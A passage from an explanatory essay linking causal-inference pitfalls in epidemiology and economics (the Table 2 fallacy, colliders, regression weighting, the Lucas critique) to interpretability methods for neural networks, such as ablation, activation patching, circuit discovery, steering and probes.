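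But smoking causes chronic lung disease, and the model held lung disease fixed. When Williamson and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the hazard ratio was 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18), which is compatible with no effect or a small harm. They reported this result in the paper and warned that neither the 0.89 nor their other estimates could be interpreted causally.

An earlier version was worded less carefully. In an open letter of May 2020, *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) complained that it described "a slight protective effect" in smokers and that people on Twitter were already repeating that smoking protects. To estimate several causal effects, they wrote, researchers need to identify the confounders of each one and analyse each separately. If the aim was not causal, they couldn't see what use a single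 hazard ratio from a large model would be. They kept the charge of a Table 2 fallacy in the subtitle of their published letter, *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* (Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden, 2021).

In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, Williamson and colleagues agreed that nobody should read the findings causally, but defended a third aim besides prediction and causal inference: describing who was dying of a new disease. They argued that such descriptions help others decide which causes to study and which data to collect.

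That is a reasonable defence of the study, but a weaker one of the 0.89. This number compares smokers with people who have never smoked but have the same lung disease, heart disease and so on, and few decisions depend on that comparison. Someone deciding whether to quit needs the total effect, and a doctor predicting a patient's risk needs the whole model. (Later evidence, including research on genes that predispose people to smoke, has pointed towards smoking making severe COVID-19 more likely.)

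But adjusting for illnesses is sometimes correct. In the same data, the hazard ratio for high blood pressure fell from 1.09 to 0.97 when Williamson and colleagues adjusted for diabetes and obesity as well as age and sex. Obesity tends to raise blood pressure, so this adjustment probably removed some confounding. In both cases, adding other conditions to the model moved a hazard ratio from above 1 to below it, and a reader needs some medical knowledge to tell which change was an improvement.

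In *Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of slides about algorithms, Tennant (2020) uses the OpenSAFELY table to argue that a transparent model is not necessarily interpretable. Tennant calls the coefficients of purely predictive models uninterpretable. This is right in that the coefficients can't be used to predict what will happen if someone quits smoking. But it goes too far for claims about the model's outputs, because an auditor can still calculate the highest possible score from the coefficients.

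### Colliders

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by a collider, or adjusting for it, creates a false association between its causes.

In the school, homework becomes a collider if it depends on motivation as well as tutoring. Measure each pupil's motivation by the hours of homework it adds, and suppose that each unit of motivation also adds 1 mark because the pupil pays more attention in class. If nothing else matters,

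homework = 0.5 × tutoring + motivation

marks = 0.2 × tutoring + 0.6 × homework + motivation

Someone who has no data on motivation can still regress marks on tutoring and homework. By the first equation, motivation equals homework − 0.5 × tutoring. Substituting this into the second gives

marks = −0.3 × tutoring + 1.6 × homework

The coefficient on tutoring is now negative, although tutoring helps every pupil and the school allocated it by lottery. If two pupils do the same amount of homework and one had less tutoring, that pupil must be more motivated, so the regression attributes the benefit of motivation to having less tutoring. A regression without homework still gives the correct total effect of 0.5. Randomising a cause therefore doesn't guarantee that its coefficient measures its effect if the analyst adjusts for something the cause affects.

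The best-known example in medicine is the birth-weight paradox. Smoking in pregnancy harms babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke have a lower death rate. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Tyler VanderWeele's explanation that low weight has many causes, some of which, such as birth defects, are much more dangerous than smoking. If the mother of a low-weight baby smokes, smoking is probably the cause, but if she doesn't, there must be another cause, which may be worse.

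An invented example shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose there are 10,000 babies of smokers and 10,000 of non-smokers. In each group, 1% have a serious birth defect, which always causes low birth weight and kills half of them. Among babies without a defect, 10% have low birth weight if the mother smokes and 2% if she doesn't. Smoking doubles the death rate of these babies from 0.5% to 1%, whatever their weight.

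| | Deaths among all babies | Deaths among low-weight babies |
|---|---|---|
| Mother smokes | 149 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 1,090 (5.5%) |
| Mother doesn't smoke | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 51 of 298 (17.1%) |

Smoking never helps a baby in this example, but low-weight babies die about a third as often if their mothers smoke.

It is less certain that colliders fully explain the real paradoxes. Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, studied a similar one in 203,990 American births. Apart from its effect through preterm birth, preeclampsia appeared to reduce the risk that the baby would die, with a risk ratio of 0.60. They adjusted for three complications that could affect both preterm birth and death, including early separation of the placenta, but the apparent protection remained. They calculated that an unmeasured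 confounder would have to strongly affect deaths to account for it. A collider is still a much more plausible explanation than preeclampsia protecting babies, but Loh and Ananth regard the paradox as unresolved.

### Which way of losing weight

A school can directly give a pupil another hour of tutoring, but a person's body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) changes only indirectly, for example through exercise, diet, surgery or illness. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that observational studies of obesity and mortality don't specify which intervention on BMI they are comparing. Different interventions can have different effects on mortality even if they lead to the same BMI, so "the effect of obesity" has no definite value.

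Suppose that everyone in a group lowers their BMI from 30 to 25. Exercise reduces a person's risk of death by 20%, liposuction leaves it unchanged, and taking up smoking to suppress the appetite raises it by 30%. If half the group exercised, 30% had liposuction and 20% took up smoking, and they all started with the same risk, the average change is

0.5 × (−20%) + 0.3 × 0% + 0.2 × 30% = −4%

Nobody who follows any of these plans should expect a 4% reduction. In another group, with more smokers, the average could be an increase.

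*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this argument would stop epidemiologists from treating any state as a cause, including high blood pressure or an inherited mutation. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since doctors learned a great deal by studying blood pressure before they had good ways to change it. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a more practical suggestion, which is to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all of them improve health by about the same amount, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. If they don't, a coefficient on BMI is a poor guide to any one treatment's effect.

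### Direct and total effects in a network

A network's components also affect the output partly through other components. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when all later components recompute their outputs. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its output from the normal run, so only the removed component's own contribution disappears. Holding the later components fixed is the same operation as holding homework fixed in the school example.

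The two can be completely different. Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit of the right answer. A later component, B, reads what A has added and makes up any shortfall:

contribution of B = ReLU(4 − contribution of A)

| | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A removed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A has a direct effect of −4 but a total effect of zero. Removing B alone also changes nothing. A researcher who removed components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the answer depends entirely on these two. Testing pairs would reveal this, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and testing them could still miss the dependence if a third component provided another backup.

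The direction of the experiment matters too. If the researcher starts with both components removed and restores either one, the logit returns to 4. Either component is sufficient for the answer, so neither is necessary. Joshi and colleagues identify a common gap in interpretability research, where researchers show that changing some components is enough to change a behaviour and then describe those components as *the* mechanism. They recommend both breaking a component in a normal run and restoring it in a corrupted one.

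### Self-repair

Real networks contain backups like B. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary described earlier. They found attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, and expected the model to fail without them. When they removed those heads, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little copied the name instead.

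A year later, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of removing that layer, and the two often differed. After they removed an attention layer, a later one contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only reason that networks develop backups.

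In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time in several families of models. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrected. One cause was that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its logits. If removing a head shrinks the stream from 10 to 8, the rescaling enlarges everything left in it by 25%, so a remaining contribution of 4 becomes 5. This happens even if no other component changes its output.

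Something similar can happen outside networks. If the school cancelled its tutoring and parents paid for private lessons instead, the total effect of the cancellation might be zero, even though the school's tutoring had taught pupils a great deal.

An auditor therefore has to decide which effect to measure. The direct effect is more useful for finding the components that normally produce a harmful answer. If the auditor plans to disable one of them, the total effect is the relevant one, and it may be small. A small total effect doesn't prove that a component is harmless, because that component may take over when someone disables another.

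### Three ways to remove a component

"Removing" a component isn't a single intervention either. Researchers have to put some number in place of its output, and they usually choose among three:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt, chosen at random.

Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the rest, and the next layer computes how far this number is from 10:

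ReLU(c − 10) + ReLU(10 − c)

The result is 1 on every prompt.

| Ablation | Value of c | Next layer's result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 1 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | +9 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 1 | 0 |

These ablations give different results about whether removing the component has an effect and in which direction, but none of them is a mistake. Zero ablation gives the right answer for an engineer who intends to delete the component. But 0 is far from anything the next layer normally receives, so the large change mostly reflects the loss of a constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the information about the prompt, but here it also creates a value that never occurs. Resample ablation uses only values that do occur, and it correctly shows that the next layer's result doesn't depend on which of them it receives. However, the borrowed value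 may carry misleading information from the other prompt or conflict with what the other components are computing.

"Remove the component" is ambiguous in the same way as "lower the BMI", because there are several ways to do either. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues tested published circuits and found that the circuits' faithfulness scores were very sensitive to the ablation method. Researchers can at least state exactly which number they inserted and run all three ablations on the same prompts. If the results agree, the choice of ablation doesn't matter much, just as similar results from several weight-loss treatments would suggest that the weight loss was responsible.

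### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often try to change a single concept by copying an activation's value along one direction from one run to another, rather than copying the whole activation. They may use an optimiser to search for the direction that changes the output most reliably. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can work perfectly even when the network never uses that direction to compute its answer.

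A small example in the style of theirs has one input, x, and three hidden units without ReLUs:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the network computes it through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ were nonzero, but h₂ is always 0.

A run with x = 1 has hidden values (1, 0, 1). We patch in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has changed the output from 1 to 5, just as it would if the direction represented x, even though h₃, which the network really uses, is still 1.

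The direction would pass other tests as well. Its value rises and falls with x on ordinary inputs because it includes h₁. Removing the direction from the run with x = 5 leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of 0, so it also seems necessary. A researcher could detect the problem by patching h₁ and h₂ separately, since neither patch has an effect alone, or by noticing that h₂ never varies on real inputs.

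Makelov and colleagues found patches of this kind in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, and also in experiments on factual recall. They did not advise researchers to abandon subspace patching, and they described a case in which it worked as intended.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the optimisation method, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Wu and colleagues still credited the examples with moving the field forward.

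The reply is a good reason not to discard every direction that fails the test, but the small network still doesn't compute its answer through h₁ and h₂. This matters if an auditor relies on the patch as a safeguard. If further training changed the output's weight on h₂ from 2 to 0, the network would behave exactly as before on ordinary inputs, but the patch would stop working. Joshi and colleagues say that such an experiment identifies a control handle, and that showing the network itself uses that variable requires further evidence.

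### Keeping only the right answers

Researchers who study a circuit often discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, since they want to explain how it succeeds. But a right answer can be a collider. Suppose one mechanism recalls a fact and another guesses from word frequencies, and each independently works on half of all prompts. The model is right if at least one works, which is 75% of the time.

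Across all prompts, the guess is right half the time, whether or not recall works. Among the prompts answered correctly, the guess is still right half the time when recall works, but it is always right when recall fails, because otherwise the answer would have been wrong. A researcher who saw only these prompts might mistake this pattern for self-repair, with guessing switching on when recall fails, although neither mechanism responds to the other.

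The researcher can settle this by disabling recall on a prompt where both mechanisms work. If the guessing mechanism then behaves as it did before, it isn't a backup in the sense that B was. The arithmetic behind the analogy with colliders proves that the bias is possible, but it isn't evidence that the bias has distorted any particular finding about a network.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

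Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder to sort claims by the evidence they need. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses some requests.

On the lowest rung, a researcher asks whether a layer's activations predict refusal. If they do, the researcher can read refusal from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. On the middle rung, the researcher sets the activations to chosen values and checks whether the refusal rate changes. If it does, intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but the researcher may not have found the only mechanism, and the intervention may not work against a new jailbreak.

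The top rung is about a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. We can't answer such a question from an average. If an intervention makes the model refuse ten prompts out of 100 that it used to accept, and accept ten that it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same even though 20 answers change.

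Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might report a patching experiment and then write that a component "encodes" a concept. The study was a pilot, and its result depends on how strictly one reads such verbs, which are sometimes just conventional in a field. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Still, a reader deciding whether a model is safe could easily take the stronger meaning, as readers of the OpenSAFELY table did.

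Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified change to specified activations, since the researcher can make that change and rerun the same prompt with the same random seed. As in regression, the researcher has to say what stays fixed in order to specify which effect is meant.

A harder question is whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test this, researchers must first decide which activations represent the recognition, what values to set them to and whether to let later layers respond. Different choices could give different answers, just as the effect of lowering a patient's BMI to 25 depends on the method used.

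## One number for many cases and new conditions

An intervention's effect may differ from person to person, even when researchers have specified the intervention and removed the confounding. A regression usually gives one coefficient for everybody. This coefficient is a weighted average of the different effects, but the fitting procedure determines the weights, and the coefficient can change even when nothing about the people has changed.

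### Weights that nobody chose

Suppose two schools of the same size, North and South, choose pupils for tutoring by lottery. At North, tutoring takes time away from revision and lowers marks by 1. At South it raises marks by 3, so the average effect across all pupils is +1. North tutors half of its pupils and South tutors a tenth.

An analyst regresses marks on tutoring and includes a separate constant for each school, so that differences between the schools can't confound the result. With schools of equal size, least squares weights each school's effect by p(1 − p), where p is the share of its pupils who get tutoring. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for North and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for South. The coefficient on tutoring is

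(0.25 × (−1) + 0.09 × 3) / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.06

The analyst would probably conclude that tutoring makes almost no difference, although it changes the marks of every pupil who gets it.

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for tutored pupils and 0 for the rest. It is largest when half the pupils get tutoring, which is also when the comparison between tutored and untutored pupils is most precise. If tutoring had the same effect in both schools, giving more weight to the more precise comparison would be the best way to estimate that effect. When the effects differ, the coefficient depends on how many places each lottery offered. If North tutored a tenth of its pupils and South tutored half, the coefficient would be 1.94, even though the effect in each school would be unchanged.

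The 0.06 does answer a question, though few people would ask it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, note that such weights match a policy that slightly raises the log-odds of treatment by the same amount everywhere. Under that policy, 25 extra pupils would get tutoring at North for every 9 at South, and the average effect on them would be 0.06. A head teacher choosing between tutoring everyone and tutoring no one needs the +1. Someone judging whether the existing tutoring has helped the pupils who got it needs their average effect:

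(0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 ≈ −0.33

So tutoring everyone would raise the average mark, but the tutoring so far has lowered the marks of the pupils who got it.

When there is only one randomised treatment, the weights are never negative, so the coefficient always lies between the smallest and largest effects. The analyst can recover both effects by adding the product of tutoring and school to the model, but has to think of doing so, because the 0.06 alone doesn't show that the schools differ.

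### Negative weights

Economists often can't randomise a treatment, so they compare how outcomes change in groups that adopt it at different times. They usually use a two-way fixed effects regression, which has a constant for each group, a constant for each period, and a coefficient on the treatment. It assumes common trends, meaning that without the treatment, outcomes in every group would have changed by the same amount. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) surveyed three years of the *American Economic Review* and found such regressions, or closely related ones, in 33 papers, which was 19% of the empirical papers, not counting laboratory experiments.

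Some of the weights in these regressions can be negative. In the table below, every outcome would have been 10 without treatment, so the treatment's effects are 1, 1 and 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 (treated) |
| Group 2 | 10 | 11 (treated) | 14 (treated) |

The regression coefficient is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, group 2 adopts the treatment and gains 1 more than group 1. Between years 2 and 3, group 1 adopts it and gains 1, but group 2 gains 3 because its effect is still growing, so the comparison gives 1 − 3 = −2. The coefficient is therefore

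(1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5

although the treatment helped every time. The trouble is that the regression uses group 2 as a control group while it is already receiving the treatment, so any growth in its effect counts against the treatment. The weights on the three effects are 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that when groups adopt a treatment at different times and then keep it, the coefficient is a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between two groups, including those in which an already treated group serves as the control. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) reports that about 26% of the treated country-years had negative weights in a study of countries that abolished primary school fees.

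Negative weights don't matter if the effect is the same everywhere, because the weights still add up to 1. To see how much they matter in practice, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalysed data on American newspapers and turnout in presidential elections from 1868 to 1928, and on union membership and the wages of young men. They compared the two-way regression with a regression of changes on changes and with their own estimator. Standard errors are in brackets.

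| Method | One more newspaper, effect on turnout | Union membership, effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | −0.11 points (0.11) | about 11% (3) |
| Changes on changes | +0.26 points (0.09) | about 6% (3) |
| Their estimator | +0.43 points (0.15) | about 4% (3) |

In the newspaper data, 40% of the weights in the two-way regression were negative. The coefficient and the true average effect could have opposite signs even if the effect of a newspaper had a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points across counties and elections. (The original study had used the regression of changes on changes, and so had at least found a positive effect.)

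In the union data, the negative weights add up to only −0.01, so they explain little of the difference. The weights tended to be smaller for workers with more schooling, who may gain less from a union, so the regression probably overstates the average gain. Workers who joined a union had started getting faster pay rises in the year before they joined. That casts doubt on the common trends assumption, and even the 4% may be too high.

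Their estimator compares groups whose treatment has just changed with groups that had the same treatment before and kept it. In the table, this would keep the comparison between years 1 and 2, which gives the right answer of 1, and drop the other. The method needs some groups whose treatment stays the same from one period to the next, and 26 of the 33 papers had or probably had such groups. It is often less precise than the usual regression. As simpler checks, *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* suggests dropping the last years of data or keeping only a fixed number of years after each group adopts the treatment. Either can remove the negative weights, but the resulting average may still be odd.

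### Several treatments at once

Randomisation within schools prevents negative weights when there is one treatment, but not when there are several. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the coefficient on one treatment can then include part of the effect of another, which they call contamination bias. In their example, two schools of equal size randomly assign pupils to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or an ordinary class. Small classes have no effect on scores in either school, and aides raise scores by 1 in school B only.

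| | Small class | Class with aide | Ordinary class | Effect of an aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| School B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1 |

A regression with a constant for each school gives small classes a coefficient of −0.47. It has only one coefficient for aides, 0.29, which is far too low for school B. The regression makes up part of the difference by setting school B's constant at about 0.53, although ordinary classes there score 0. Pupils in small classes at school B also score 0, so they appear to fall below their school's level. Since 90% of all pupils in small classes are at school B, the regression attributes this gap to small classes. A head teacher might abolish small classes because of this coefficient, even though it comes entirely from the effect of aides.

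The example is a simplified version of Project STAR, an experiment in 79 Tennessee schools in the 1980s. In the real kindergarten data, small classes raised test scores by an estimated 5.3 percentile points, and contamination accounted for only about 0.16 points of that. The effects varied a lot between schools but happened to be almost unrelated to the contamination weights. If the two had been correlated in the worst possible way, the bias could have been ten times as large.

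Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked eight other studies. They found no evidence of contamination in the six experiments, including STAR, but substantial contamination in two of three observational studies of racial disparities. This makes sense because an experimenter usually keeps treatment shares similar across sites, whereas racial groups are spread very unevenly across places and schools.

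An analyst can avoid the bias by letting each treatment's effect differ between schools and then averaging over the pupils. If some schools have too few pupils in one kind of class, it may be better to estimate one treatment at a time, leaving out pupils who got the other. The estimates for different treatments then use different weights, which makes them hard to compare. A third method reweights the pupils so that every treatment's average uses the same weights. All three methods need the original data, and an auditor who had only the coefficients couldn't tell whether the estimates were biased.

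### When a policy changes the coefficient

Swapping the tutoring shares changed the coefficient even though the effect of tutoring on each pupil stayed the same. People may also change their behavior in response to a new policy, and the relationship the regression measured may then disappear.

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that over almost a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Similarly, as American unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Many economists concluded that a government could use this relationship, called the Phillips curve, to trade somewhat higher inflation for more jobs. But in 1975 American unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%, both far higher than in the early 1960s.

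The standard explanation is that inflation also depends on the inflation people expect, because they take it into account when they set wages and prices. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment)

with everything in per cent. As long as everyone expects 2%, this is the same as 5 − 0.5 × unemployment, and a regression on data from those years would fit perfectly. A government that reads the coefficient of −0.5 as a trade-off might push unemployment down from 6% to 4%, expecting inflation to settle at 3%. If people expect each year's inflation to equal the last, it will be 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 12% in the tenth.

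Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s, and Robert Lucas turned it into a general criticism of economic models in 1976. The coefficients in such models partly reflect decisions that people make in response to the current policy, so a new policy can change the coefficients that a government used to choose it. More data from the old policy wouldn't solve this problem, even if it made the estimates more precise. Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions themselves, which is sensible but only works if the new model's parameters stay the same when the policy changes.

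The critique shows that coefficients can change, but the change may be small. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that changes in American monetary policy had been too small to noticeably shift the coefficients of common forecasting models. An auditor therefore has to find out how far the proposed policy departs from those in the data, and the coefficients don't contain that information.

### A sepsis model in another hospital

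A model can also perform worse than expected in a new place even when nobody has responded to it. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty for large coefficients, and Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. By Epic's own figures, the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't between 76% and 83% of the time.

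Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from a difference in estimand, and the new hospital may not be the main reason for it. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, their figure rose to 80%, well within Epic's range. By then doctors have often noticed that something is wrong, and their tests and orders show up in the record. The model may have been reasonably good at recognising sepsis once it had begun but poor at predicting it.

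Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and that their administrators could see its full formula. But administrators couldn't have learned from the formula how well the model ranks patients, because that depends on who the patients are and when doctors act. Wong and colleagues needed patient records to measure this. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

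### Averages over prompts

When researchers patch or ablate part of a network, they usually report the average effect over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues point out that this average is all that the experiment identifies, even if researchers go on to describe what the component does in general. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit for refusing when a request is in English, and subtracts 1 when it is in another language. If a quarter of the test prompts are in English, the average effect is

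0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0

A researcher who ranked heads by their average effect would leave this one out of the circuit, although it affects every answer. It might rank near the top if the researcher used only English prompts.

Interpretability researchers are in a better position than the analyst of the two schools. They know the weights because they chose the prompts and count each one equally. They can also rerun each prompt without the head and measure the effect, which the analyst can't do for a pupil. Plotting the effect on each prompt, or averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs, would reveal the head's influence. The comparison with regression therefore holds for the averages researchers publish but not for the evidence they could collect.

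Measuring the effect separately for each kind of prompt also helps to predict the average effect when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate on harmful requests by 40 percentage points in English and by 5 in other languages. If 90% of the test prompts are in English, the average increase is 36.5 points. If only 30% of users write in English, we should expect 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 points. This assumes that the effect within each language stays the same and that users don't send new kinds of request. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions explicitly, using the statistical theory of transportability, which describes when an effect measured in one setting carries over to another.

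### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence that a circuit holds beyond the prompts used to find it comes from networks that researchers trained to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights were for networks of this kind.)

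They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes (individual neurons and channels), that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which is a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The algorithm froze all other nodes at their average activation over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full network severely harmed the network's performance on that task.

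The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the quotation should close.

A circuit for nested lists allows a stronger test. The network has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. One attention head estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough. If this is right, the network should make mistakes on long nested lists, because two open brackets are 20% of 10 tokens but 5% of 40. Gao and colleagues found that the full network did fail on long nested lists. They also made it close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Ordinary networks of similar ability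 also failed on the long lists.

The researchers deduced a fault from the mechanism, predicted which inputs would trigger it, and confirmed the prediction on the full network, which is what an auditor would want to do with a readable model. But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because these seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

The method is unlikely to work directly on the largest models, because sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators that convert activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second attempt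 on a different task.

### Circuits outside the prompts that produced them

Freezing the unused nodes at their averages, called mean ablation, is a fairly lenient test. Resample ablation is stricter, and the researchers found it much harder to pass in early experiments. They still thought mean ablation was good enough for most purposes, because unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it.

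A 2026 replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program gives reasons to doubt this. The researcher trained sparse transformers on simple stories and confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary networks and that the circuits look interpretable. But four kinds of evidence suggested that the full network often wasn't using those circuits.

The normal task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". One test used a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The network had no reason to have learned this, yet the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed about 10 nodes. Circuit size is therefore somewhat informative, but a small and accurate circuit can exist for a behaviour the network doesn't have.

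The circuits could also lack steps that the network depends on. One attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the full network but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because its remaining nodes happened to respond to names and almost nothing else.

Some nodes changed meaning when the rest of the network was removed. One was active in the negative direction on women's names in the circuit, but in the positive direction on men's names in the full network. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full network.

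The last test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the network should continue with "him". The researcher ran the algorithm only on sentences with one man and one woman. On those, a circuit can use the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second, and both rules give the same answer. If the sentence has Leo and Jose, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full network was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the algorithm 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that did well on the original sentences. Many of the circuits from those runs were wrong on almost every sentence with two people of the same gender.

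As with the two identical age columns, the prompts can't show which rule the network uses, and the algorithm picks whichever makes the smaller circuit or comes first. A researcher could tell the rules apart by including sentences for which they predict different outputs, but only after thinking of both rules.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning algorithm than against sparse networks. The replication also set unused nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a very simple task. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit correctly predicted how the full network would fail. In both studies, the most informative evidence came from inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

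### Steering and probes on new prompts

Steering means adding a fixed direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way, for example towards refusing. Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering for dozens of behaviours in 2024. On average, steering often changed behaviour as intended, but the effect varied greatly between prompts, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on close to half the prompts. Many directions still worked when the researchers changed the model's instructions, but several did not.

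A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a concept from a network's activations or from the features of an SAE. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAE features. When the test data differed from the training data, probes on SAE features did worse than probes on raw activations. One might have expected the opposite, since each feature is supposed to represent one concept and a probe could ignore the irrelevant ones.

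Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result that year for detecting harmful requests. A probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of data it had not been trained on. A probe limited to about 20 SAE features did well on the kinds of data it had been trained on but clearly worse on other kinds.

Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to identification, meaning that the training data didn't determine which features should carry over, and they don't think researchers should give up on SAEs. Their explanation seems right but incomplete. The probes on raw activations were trained on the same data and carried over better, so what the SAE left out probably explains some of the failures.

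### Testing the worst case

Most of the tests above measure average performance, and random samples usually miss rare failures. If an explanation of a network is wrong on one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts will give it a perfect score about 90% of the time.

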